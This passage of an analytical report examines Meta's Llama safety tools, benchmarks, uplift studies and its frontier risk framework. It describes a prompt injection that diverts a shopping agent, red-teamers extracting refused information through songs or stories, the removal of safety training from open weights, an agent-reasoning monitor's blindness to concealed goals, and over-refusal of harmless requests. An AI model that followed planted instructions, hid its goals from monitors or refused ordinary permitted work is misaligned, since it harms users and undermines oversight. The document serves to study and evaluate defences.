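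Newer versions of Llama Guard have not reliably done better. Llama Guard 4 scored below its predecessor on RTP-LX. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on written safety policies, reports average scores of 0.00 for Llama Guard 1, 0.69 for Llama Guard 2, 0.45 for the larger Llama Guard 3 and 0.47 for Llama Guard 4.

### CyberSecEval

The other half of Purple Llama tests models instead of filtering them. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) checked whether models that write code produce insecure code or comply with requests to help with cyberattacks.

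The test for insecure programming uses 189 rules that recognise 50 kinds of risky practice in eight programming languages. Software used these rules to find risky lines in a large body of open-source code. In one kind of test, the model receives the ten lines before a risky one and has to continue the code. In the other, another language model turns the passage into a written instruction, and the model under test writes code to match. Software then checks the result against the same rules. The score is the share of all tests, of both kinds, that the model passes.

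Across seven models from Meta and OpenAI, 30% of the suggested code was insecure on average. The real figure was probably higher. Bhatt and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 96% of the code their detection rules flagged was insecure, but that the rules caught only 79% of the insecure code. If those rates hold for the whole test, about 36% of the code was insecure. Models that programmed better also made more insecure suggestions, and the researchers suspected this was because they learn more from their training data, including its bad habits. Meta's most capable programming model in the test, a version of Code Llama, passed only 75% of the time.

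To measure help with cyberattacks, security engineers drafted requests and used a language model to expand them into 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten types of attacker activity. A second model judged whether each reply would help an attacker. The tested models complied with 53% of the requests on average. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 such prompt collections, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running family of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. It also notes that the first release gives no statistic for agreement between raters. This matters because experts could reasonably disagree about many of the requests, since a security tester and a criminal may both ask how to scan a network.

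In *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), Meta's researchers acknowledged this ambiguity and added a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model rejects because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. Without it, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They found that many models could help with most borderline but legitimate requests while still refusing most malicious ones.

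The second version of CyberSecEval also tested for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an application passes to its model, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. Willison (2023), in *8th December 2023*, had complained the day after the launch that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and described it wrongly. The tests came four months later, and the attacks succeeded between 26% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. Models also complied with 13% to 47% of requests to abuse a code interpreter. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that training alone had not solved the problem and that applications needed their own guardrails.

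CyberSecEval 4 shifted the emphasis to defence. It includes AutoPatchBench, in which an AI system has to repair 136 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ code (Meta, 2025). *CyberSOCEval* (2025), which Meta made with the security firm CrowdStrike for the same suite, tests models on the everyday work of analysts who protect a company's network. As of September 2025, models answered about 15% to 28% of the questions on malware correctly and 43% to 53% of those on threat reports, according to Cyber Security News. The shift matches Zuckerberg's theory that widely available AI helps defenders, and the new benchmarks give developers a target to train towards. They don't test the theory, which would require comparing how much the same models help defenders and attackers.

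### LlamaFirewall and the check on an agent's reasoning

By 2025 developers were building agents, systems that browse, send messages and run code on a user's behalf. A successful prompt injection against an agent can leak private data or spend money, while one against a chatbot may only produce an embarrassing answer. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presented a package of three defences for agents, to be used alongside any safety training the model has had.

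Prompt Guard 2, the fastest of the three, is a small classifier that scans incoming text for known styles of attack. It and its predecessor both score about 0.98 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure averaged over all thresholds, but such an overall score can mislead. When Chennabasappa and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless English prompts raised an alarm, the first version caught 21% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. A smaller variant for cheap hardware caught 89% and did worse in other languages. The first version was designed to recognise any attempt to divert an agent, which caused too many false alarms because a classifier without access to the user's request cannot distinguish a diversion from a legitimate instruction.

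AlignmentCheck covers that case. After each step, a second, larger language model receives the user's original request, a record of the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and the action the agent has just chosen, and checks whether that action serves the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy Halloween supplies, but an instruction planted in a search result leads the agent to start listing the apartments the user has saved in a rental app. Listing apartments isn't dangerous in itself, so a filter for harmful content would let it pass. AlignmentCheck flags it because it is unrelated to the shopping. The application can then halt the agent before the action takes effect.

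CodeShield, the third component, scans the code an agent writes for insecure practices. It is based on the CyberSecEval rules and has the same measured accuracy, with 96% of alarms correct and 79% of insecure code found.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two components on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, using recorded runs by ten models.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
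|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The combination stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but it also blocked about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would have completed. The figure for attacks is a best case, because all the recorded attacks were of one type and nobody had designed them to get past LlamaFirewall. A real attacker can study the published code and adapt. AlignmentCheck also needs a large model to work well. Small models stopped attacks too, but they blocked so much legitimate work that the agents became far less useful.

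AlignmentCheck is the Purple Llama tool that comes closest to addressing loss of control. Its developers say it detects "goal misalignment", and in principle it would flag an agent that openly departed from its user's request for any reason, including a goal of its own. But they designed it against outside attackers, and they instruct the checking model to assume an action is fine when in doubt. They also say it is accurate partly because agents tend to state their intentions. An agent diverted by a web page, for example, will often write that it is following the page's instructions. Neither benchmark includes an agent that deliberately conceals its goal. The tool is therefore a small exception to the second prediction, since it was built for an ordinary security problem and only partly applies to loss of control, the problem LeCun dismissed.

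### Who uses the tools

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production and that, in internal use, CodeShield resolves about 90% of cases in under 70 milliseconds, fast enough to leave on. SecurityWeek reported that Meta also launched a Llama Defenders Program, which gives selected partners AI tools for their security operations.

The tools are also easy to obtain elsewhere. Microsoft lists Llama Guard 3 in its catalogue, NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* offers Llama Guard 4 for commercial use, and Mozilla.ai has built Llama Guard into a library that lets developers call different classifiers in the same way. Availability is weak evidence of use, however, because a catalogue entry costs a cloud company little and may attract few customers. Meta announced more than 100 million downloads of Llama models when it launched Purple Llama, but that figure doesn't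 measure how many of those copies ran behind a filter.

Evidence from researchers is firmer, because they publish which tests they ran. The British government's AI Security Institute maintains an adapted version of Meta's suite among its public evaluations. Its *CyberSecEval 4* leaves out the prototypes for automatic patching and for measuring how much autonomous systems help attackers, until these have "more grounded implementations". *PGuard* (November 2026) uses CyberSecEval 3 to test whether its classifier recognises cybersecurity risks. Three years after the first release, a government institute and the makers of a competing tool still found Meta's tests worth running, so Meta achieved much of what it set out to do with the tests. Whether Llama Guard protects many people in everyday applications remains unknown.

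### Safeguards that a user can leave out

The case for Purple Llama is that safety work takes money and expertise that small developers lack. A two-person company that builds a tutoring app cannot assemble a red team or label 14,000 conversations. If a usable filter is free, the app will probably have one, and most people use language models through apps like this rather than by running the weights themselves. The moderation services that Inan and colleagues compared with Llama Guard applied fixed policies and could be reached only over the internet, whereas a school or a hospital can adapt Llama Guard to its own rules and keep its conversations private. Developers can also use it with any company's model.

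The objection to Llama Guard is that nobody who downloads open weights has to install it. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will run it without the filter, however accurate the filter is. In a closed release, the company runs the filter on its own servers, so users can try to fool it but cannot switch it off.

Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weights model from August 2026, shows how much discretion this leaves. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post from the platform that distributes the weights, recommends the model for use on a person's own machine, where nobody else sees the prompts. That privacy benefits users but also rules out monitoring for abuse. When people use the model through a hosting company, that company chooses the safeguards. Opper's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a page from a firm that resells access to models, lists one host that runs no abuse classifier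 and another that monitors by default but keeps no records.

Each argument is right about some of the tools, depending on whom they protect. LlamaFirewall protects the person who installs it. Someone whose agent reads email wants to stop strangers from taking over the agent, so making the defence optional does little harm. The same goes for CodeShield, since few developers want insecure code. But when Llama Guard stops a user from getting help with a crime, it protects third parties from that user, who decides whether to run it when the weights are open. Honest developers will often install it anyway to protect their customers and their company's reputation, and this prevents many ordinary harms. It does nothing to stop a determined criminal who has a copy of the weights, for whom the only remaining technical barriers are the model's safety training and the limits of its abilities.

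## Tests of the open Llama models before and after release

Between 2023 and 2025 Meta tested how well its Llama models refused harmful requests and how much they could help an attacker. The results are now of historical interest, because those models were far weaker than the ones of late 2026 and Meta kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed. They still show how Meta judged a model safe to release openly, a decision it could not reverse.

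### The leak of the first Llama

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within days the weights were on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and they also appeared on the message board 4chan, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. Meta could no longer take the model back or know who had it.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk (US Senate, 2023). They noted that Meta's paper and model card for Llama reported little safety testing apart from measurements of bias. As an example of the result, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretended to be a person's son and asked for money, but Llama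 wrote it.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the first Llama was a research model that Meta had not yet trained to behave as an assistant. The misuse the senators could document was also minor. People had used Llama to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. But the senators' main complaint was that Meta had lacked foresight, and the leak supported it. They asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to release. Meta published its first such policy in 2025.

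The senators conceded that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that closed ones concentrate power in a few companies. VentureBeat reported that some experts nevertheless saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

A month later Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, having done far more safety work on it. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the release, describes how Meta used fine-tuning to make the model safer.

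The researchers began by having annotators write prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, along with the answer the model should give instead. Each prompt combined a risky topic, such as theft, self-harm or medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so the researchers moved on to a method that only requires people to compare answers.

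In this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators picked the safest of several answers to the same adversarial prompt. The researchers trained a separate model, the safety reward model, to predict these choices and score any answer for safety. They then adjusted Llama 2 to make high-scoring answers more likely. A second reward model scored helpfulness. Using two reward models makes sense because helpfulness and safety can conflict, as when a user asks for a scam email. An early version of Llama 2 wrote one that asked for $10,000, and the version trained this way refused.

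The researchers next used context distillation. They placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt and recorded the model's answer, which was usually safer. They then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Because the technique could make an already good answer vague, they kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

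Meta also recruited more than 350 people for red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. The testers found, for instance, that early versions would reveal information in a song or a story that they refused to give when asked directly. The researchers used these findings in further training and measured progress by how many successful attacks a tester could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter version, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new version rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked on its predecessor.

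The final test used 1,974 adversarial prompts, and three people rated each answer. The 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a violating answer to 4.45% of the prompts, or about 88. Falcon, a rival open model, had a rate of 3.88%, partly because its answers were often only a sentence or two long. The paper gives the other rates only in a chart, and its text describes Llama 2 as comparable to or better than its competitors, including ChatGPT. Meta chose the prompts and wrote the rules for judging the answers, and its researchers warned that other choices could change the results.

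These numbers mostly describe ordinary misuse by people typing prompts in English. The red team also tested whether Llama 2 could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but the researchers published no figures. They wrote that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". An outsider cannot tell from this how the testers tried to get help or what they would have counted as a serious finding.

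Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added up to 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose and average helpfulness held steady. The model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. According to The Information, Meta's senior leaders came to think that Llama 2 was too "safe" and wanted Llama 3 to be more willing to discuss contentious subjects.

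Meta's researchers tuned Llama 3 to limit both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that the largest version, combined with Llama Guard, was at least as safe as two competing systems in every language it supported. The researchers did not name the competitors because the tests were internal to Meta and nobody outside could reproduce the results.

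### The Llama 3 uplift studies

For Llama 3, Meta ran two uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. A refusal rate doesn't measure this, because it only tracks how a model responds to bad requests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual design, in which some participants have a language model and the internet, others have only the internet, and experts rate what each group produces. The difference between the groups' ratings is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do.

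*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 helps people hack computers. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical jobs but no security expertise. Each had an hour to try to break into a practice machine using search engines, then an hour on a different machine of similar difficulty using both search engines and Llama 3. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control of the machine.

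With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts using it completed 6% fewer phases and saved under two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model.

This is decent evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people's success varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. Even if a model doubled people's success rate from 20% to 40%, a simpler experiment with 30 people in each group, one with the model and one without, would fail to find a significant difference about three times in five. Meta's design was somewhat more sensitive because it compared each person's results with and without the model. But everyone used Llama 3 second, so practice from the first hour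 may have improved the results with the model. Some participants were also running late for meetings by then, which may have worsened them.

The second study, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, tested planning for chemical and biological attacks. Teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. The control teams could use the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This made the study a fairly demanding test of what the model could contribute. Experts then scored how each plan dealt with acquiring, producing, weaponising and delivering the agent, based on the plan's accuracy, detail and chance of avoiding detection.

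The researchers found no significant uplift, either overall or in the chemical and biological scenarios separately. They concluded that releasing Llama 3 posed a low risk of making such attacks more likely. But their account omits the number of teams, the scores and the margin of error. They say a statistical analysis confirmed that the sample was large enough, without stating how small an effect it could detect.

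Because of those omissions, a reader of the paper cannot tell whether "no significant uplift" means that plans written with Llama 3 scored 2% better, give or take 5%, or 20% better, give or take 25%. In the first case, the release was probably harmless in this respect. The separate results for chemical and biological weapons add little reassurance, because each rests on only part of the sample, and a smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect.

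Other studies from the period make Meta's finding more believable. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, found that every study comparing a language model with internet access, including one with 45 participants, had reported no significant increase in risk. Like Meta, Anthropic published too little about its testing, reporting "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without full details of its method or of statistical significance. The review also points out that knowledge alone is not enough for a biological attack. Even a good plan requires materials and laboratory skill, neither of which Meta's study tested.

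Wan and colleagues also ran tests without human participants. In the most ambitious, Llama 3 tried to carry out a ransomware attack by itself on a simulated network. It found open ports and some weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit them failed. In a test of personalised phishing, where another language model played the victim, four human judges gave the largest Llama 3 an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The ransomware test is the closest that Meta's published work on Llama came to examining a model acting alone, and even there the testers had told the model to attack. The papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3 report no test of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist correction. This fits the second prediction, although few people in 2024 thought models were capable enough for such tests to find much.

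### Versions that nobody tested

An uplift study covers the model and tools its participants used. Once the weights are public, other people can modify the model in ways that affect the result.

The most obvious change to an open model is to make it stop refusing requests. Researchers outside Meta have repeatedly removed the safety training from open models at little cost. This wasn't necessary for Llama 2, because Meta also released the pretrained version, which had no safety training. The researchers advised developers to add their own safeguards before using that version.

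Removing refusals might change the uplift results, depending on why Llama 3 failed to help. If it answered participants' requests but added nothing to what they could find with a search engine, a version without refusals would do no better. If it declined some requests, the null result was partly due to its safety training, which an attacker could remove. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used versions without safety training so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. Neither account of the human studies specifies whether Meta did the same.

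People can also make a model more capable by fine-tuning it on specialised data or building it into software that lets it plan, run code and learn from its mistakes. Wan and colleagues left these methods out of the ransomware test and warned that skilled attackers who used them might be more successful. They cited work at Google in which such software made language models significantly better at finding security flaws. The software did not change the models' weights, so a downloaded model can become more capable than it was when tested at release.

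This objection has a limit, because fine-tuning a weak model doesn't make it a strong one, and someone with the data and expertise to teach Llama about weapons needs its help less. The danger is greatest when an altered model spreads one person's expertise to many people who lack it. A lab can estimate that risk before release by altering the model as a well-equipped attacker would and running the uplift study on the result. Meta's published studies of Llama 3 didn't include this step.

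The developer of a closed model can test it again when new techniques appear and restrict it if the results are bad. Meta could also have retested Llama 3 after releasing its weights, but a bad result would have served only as a warning.

### What Meta published for Llama 4

Llama 4 was more capable than Llama 3, but Meta published less about its safety. Meta announced the new models on 5 April 2025 in *The Llama 4 herd*, a blog post mostly about features and performance, and published a model card for each, such as *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*. According to the extract reproduced by ConductAtlas, the card lists three "critical risk areas" that Meta gave extra attention: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; child safety; and cyberattacks. TechTarget reported that Meta also used an automated red teaming tool, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, throughout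 training to expose weaknesses.

Meta tested Llama 4 for catastrophic misuse but didn't publish a research paper like those for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no such paper and notes that Meta's public code runs the models but doesn't show how the company trained them. Meta also published no uplift study of Llama 4 with participants, a control group and a result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* left out important numbers, but it described the design of its uplift experiment, so readers could criticise it. In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd*, an outside technical review, still based its account of the safeguards on what Meta had described publicly.

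Amazon published more about a model from the same season. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how its researchers combined automated tests with independent uplift studies to decide whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons risk. The automated tests included 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 408 on chemistry. Another automated test measured whether the model could find and correct errors that the researchers had inserted into laboratory protocols, which is closer to practical work than recalling facts. The report also includes charts comparing the model with its sibling, Nova Pro, on weapons knowledge and hacking challenges.

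Amazon did not enter AI out of fear of catastrophe either, so a lack of safety-minded founders doesn't explain why Meta published so little. Still, one rival is too few to establish an industry norm. Haste may partly explain Meta's limited publication, given the pressure on the Llama 4 team. Amazon also kept its model closed and could have corrected a mistake after release, so Meta had more reason to show outsiders its evidence before releasing an open model.

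The launch also made it unclear which version of a model Meta had tested. The company advertised that Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model, had come second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* reports that researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the ranked version was not the one the public could download. The ranking measured popularity, and there is no evidence that Meta also ran its safety tests on a different version from the one it released. Still, readers of any Llama 4 result need to know which version it describes.

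### ChatBIT and the limits of Meta's terms

Meta's licences and usage policies forbid certain uses of its models, including military ones. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that Meta has trouble enforcing the military ban because anyone can modify a model once it is public.

The best-documented violation came to light in November 2024, when Reuters reported on a paper from that June in which six Chinese researchers described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They built ChatBIT by adding their own parameters to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model so that it could gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the Reuters story, identifies the model as Llama 2, while Mobile World Live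 calls it only Llama 13B.

The paper is good evidence that Meta's terms did not stop a determined user. It is much weaker evidence of harm, since it describes the development of a tool for "potential" military applications, not its deployment. It also does not show that China would have lacked such a tool without Meta. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the United States could keep China away from AI advances, because the two countries' best scientists work together so much. China also had strong open models. In the phishing test by Wan and colleagues, the automated judge rated Qwen 2, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters, as significantly better than the largest Llama 3 at achieving its goals.

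ChatBIT also shows the problem with testing only the released version. An organisation that Meta had never approved further trained a general-purpose model for its own purpose, where Meta could not observe it. The public knows about ChatBIT mainly because its developers published a paper. Users who publish nothing would be much harder to find, so the small number of documented cases is a poor guide to how often misuse occurs.

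### Meta's three replies

Meta has defended its open releases by arguing that the models add little to what a search engine provides, that outside inspection makes open models safer, and that the misused version of Llama was old.

The tests best support the claim about search engines. Both Llama 3 studies rightly used people with internet access as the comparison group, and neither found significant uplift. Together with similar results for other models, this makes it fairly likely that Llama 3 gave would-be attackers little practical help in 2024. The missing data and the untested versions weaken this conclusion, but no published uplift study of Llama contradicts it.

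However, the argument depends on what counts as already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy specifies the web as of around 2023. Without a fixed date, each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of attempts at some crime succeed using the 2023 web, and that each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Comparing each model with everything released before it would show a small increase every time, probably too small to be significant. After the fifth model, the success rate would have doubled to 20%, though every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

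Meta's researchers sometimes used the looser kind of baseline. Wan and colleagues concluded from the phishing test that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than the public and closed alternatives. This reasoning is fair for one release, but it would justify releasing any model that is no worse than its competitors, however dangerous they had all become. A closed model is also an imperfect baseline for an open one, because the developer of a closed model can still cut off a user who abuses it.

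The Llama 2 paper also makes Zuckerberg's argument about outside inspection, saying that collaboration would make the models "better and safer". Outsiders have found many weaknesses in Meta's models and tools. But the uplift studies didn't test the paper's claim, which requires flaws to be fixed as well as found. Meta can repair the next version, and honest developers will probably install it. People who prefer the flawed version can keep it, as the senators pointed out in 2023. Meta also limits inspection by withholding its training code and the results of its weapons tests.

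Mobile World Live reported that Meta rejected the allegation about ChatBIT and considered a single outdated version of Llama unimportant. Meta was probably right about the model's quality, since a 13-billion-parameter model was modest even when Meta released it. If the much larger Llama 3 gave hackers no measurable advantage, an older and smaller model is unlikely to have given them one, although Meta never tested how well either could support military intelligence. But the reply is a poor defence of open release in general, because the people who adapted the old Llama could also download its successors when they were new.

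## Written policy: the 2025 Frontier AI Framework and its 2026 revision

On 3 February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on when a model is too capable to release. Two senators had asked Zuckerberg twenty months earlier whether the company had one. The framework covers only catastrophic risks. Meta had promised it in May 2024, when Meta and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

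A policy is good evidence of which dangers a company takes seriously and what it is willing to promise, but not of what the company does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently.

Meta presented the framework as a way to keep releasing models. Its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology, and argued that a balanced approach to risk would protect innovation. But the framework acknowledged that Meta might build a model too dangerous to release. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, called this a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open models.

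### Outcomes, scenarios and levels

Meta (2025) started from six catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent:

- an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a large company's network that follows best security practice
- automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them
- widespread economic damage from fraud and scams run at scale
- the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill
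- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, as capable as known agents, to highly skilled people
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

An outcome had to meet four criteria to make the list. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. It had to be catastrophic. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already achieve it with existing tools at that scale, cost or level of skill. And its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

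Meta then held workshops with experts to work out threat scenarios, which describe how a model could help bring about each outcome, and the abilities a model would need for each scenario. In one scenario for the fourth outcome, a small group of unskilled people can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. The model would need abilities such as reproducing complete procedures and interpreting scientific data, including images. If a model did well enough on such abilities, Meta would test whether it could enable the scenario, perhaps with an uplift study, and use the result to place the model at one of three levels.

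| Level in 2025 | Trigger | Measure | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Do not release | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release |

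"Stop" meant that Meta would pause development while it checked whether any other barrier stood between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario to the framework and reassess the model, which could then drop to the high level. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had identified adequate mitigations. This makes some sense, because a threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, but it also allowed Meta to respond to a crossed threshold by adding a further one.

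The 2025 framework set no numerical limits. Meta said the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift with definitive numbers, so experts would deliberate and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. Vague limits were common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for the non-profit SaferAI, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

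### An attack in half the time

Under the 2025 definition, a model uniquely enables a threat scenario if it is "an essential controlling factor" and the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This is a demanding test. Suppose a group of expert criminals can already break into a well-defended company network and steal its secrets in ten weeks, and a new model cuts this to five. They can now attack about twice as many companies a year, and each victim has half as long to notice.

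The model does not uniquely enable the attack, since the group would have succeeded without it. Meta's scenario for this outcome also required complete automation, but people still do much of the work in this attack. The model therefore could not reach the critical level, and Meta could continue developing it. It would probably reach the high level, because halving the time of an attack looks like significant uplift. Meta would then not release the model until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. But Meta had not defined "significant" with a number, so it could also have decided that the uplift was not significant.

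The verdict also depends on how Meta words the scenario. The same model would be critical if the scenario specified a break-in within six weeks, because the group could not manage that without the model, but not if the limit were twelve weeks. Meta's scenario mentioned an attack "in short amount of time" without giving a figure. Meta withheld the full details of its scenarios while it considered how to balance transparency and security, so an outsider could not run this test.

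The Center for AI Policy asked how the definition of "critical" would apply if another model could do the same thing. Read literally, it would cover neither of two equally dangerous models from different companies, because each company could truthfully say that the attack would happen without its model. The group also objected that Meta's first tests checked whether a model had all the abilities a scenario required, so Meta might never further examine a model that helped greatly with one step. The "high" risk level partly meets this objection because it covers models that greatly improve performance on key tasks, but only if Meta's testers get as far as measuring that improvement.

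Meta justified the strict wording by arguing that a dangerous ability alone doesn't prove that a model makes harm more likely. It wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" and holding back models with large benefits. That is a fair concern for a company that gives models away, because withholding a model that gives attackers no additional help deprives honest users of it without protecting anyone. But a model that only speeds up an attack still helps the attacker, and the word "uniquely" excluded such models from the only risk level at which Meta promised to stop development.

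### Loss of control in the first version

All six outcomes involve people misusing a model, and none involves a model escaping its developers' control. Meta mentioned that deception might make test results unreliable and that automated AI research might make a model more capable, but it gave neither one its own outcome or threat scenario.

Meta's stated reason is close to LeCun's view. The company wrote that it would focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "theoretical risks" from abilities that the technology it was building might not plausibly have. The Center for AI Policy found this strange at the start of 2025, when experts expected agents to be that year's major trend.

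In METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, eight covered automated AI research, autonomy, misalignment or loss of control, and Meta's was one of the four that did not. This omission is the clearest support so far for the prediction that a lab led by skeptics will leave loss of control out of its policies. But Amazon's policy covered automated AI research, so a company without safety-minded founders could still include such risks.

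### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta renamed the framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in version 2, dated 7 April 2026. It published this version with its report on Muse Spark and described it as "more rigorous", arguing that more advanced models require a more advanced approach to safety. The change log lists new thresholds and measures, loss of control as a third area of risk, named decision-makers and several kinds of public report.

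| Level in 2026 | Trigger | Measure | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Develop with mitigations | Stricter control of access to the weights, as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy with mitigations | Stricter control of access, with protection against theft and tampering |
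| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy | Depends on the deployment |

A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor". According to the change log, this replaces "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for the high and critical levels. That description is slightly oversimplified, because the high level depended on "significant uplift" in 2025 and the critical level still includes "uniquely enable" in 2026.

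In the 2026 revision's network scenario, a model only has to contribute substantially to an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, at significantly less cost or in significantly less time than would be feasible without frontier AI. The scenario no longer requires complete automation or a victim with the best defences. Cutting the criminals' attack from ten weeks to five fits this description well, so the model's risk is at least high. It is critical if the model could make the same contribution before release, for example because the criminals could steal the weights. Under the 2025 rules, this speed-up alone could hardly have made it critical.

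The required response has become softer, but by less than the new labels suggest. "Do not release until the risk is moderate" and "deploy only if the risk is moderate" permit the same thing. Version 2 is stricter in one respect, because Meta must implement and validate its safeguards before it continues developing a critical-risk model, whereas in 2025 it only had to identify them. But Meta removed the explicit instruction to pause, and it removed the rules that limited access to a small number of experts for critical-risk models and a core research team for high-risk ones. An investigator could have checked whether Meta followed those rules, while "develop with mitigations" depends much more on Meta's own judgment that its mitigations work.

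Meta applied the new rule in July 2026, when it released Muse Spark 1.1. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model had reached the high level before mitigations, but Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. The report still uses the terms of version 2, and no later version of the framework had appeared by then. Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next update is due by April 2027.

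### Other gaps that version 2 closes

Several other changes make the framework stronger. First, Version 2 compares a threat with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". This keeps the baseline from moving as new models come out, which would let small increases from successive models add up unnoticed. But it contradicts the glossary, where the control group in an uplift study still has access to existing AI models. If Meta's testers follow the glossary, the baseline will keep moving.

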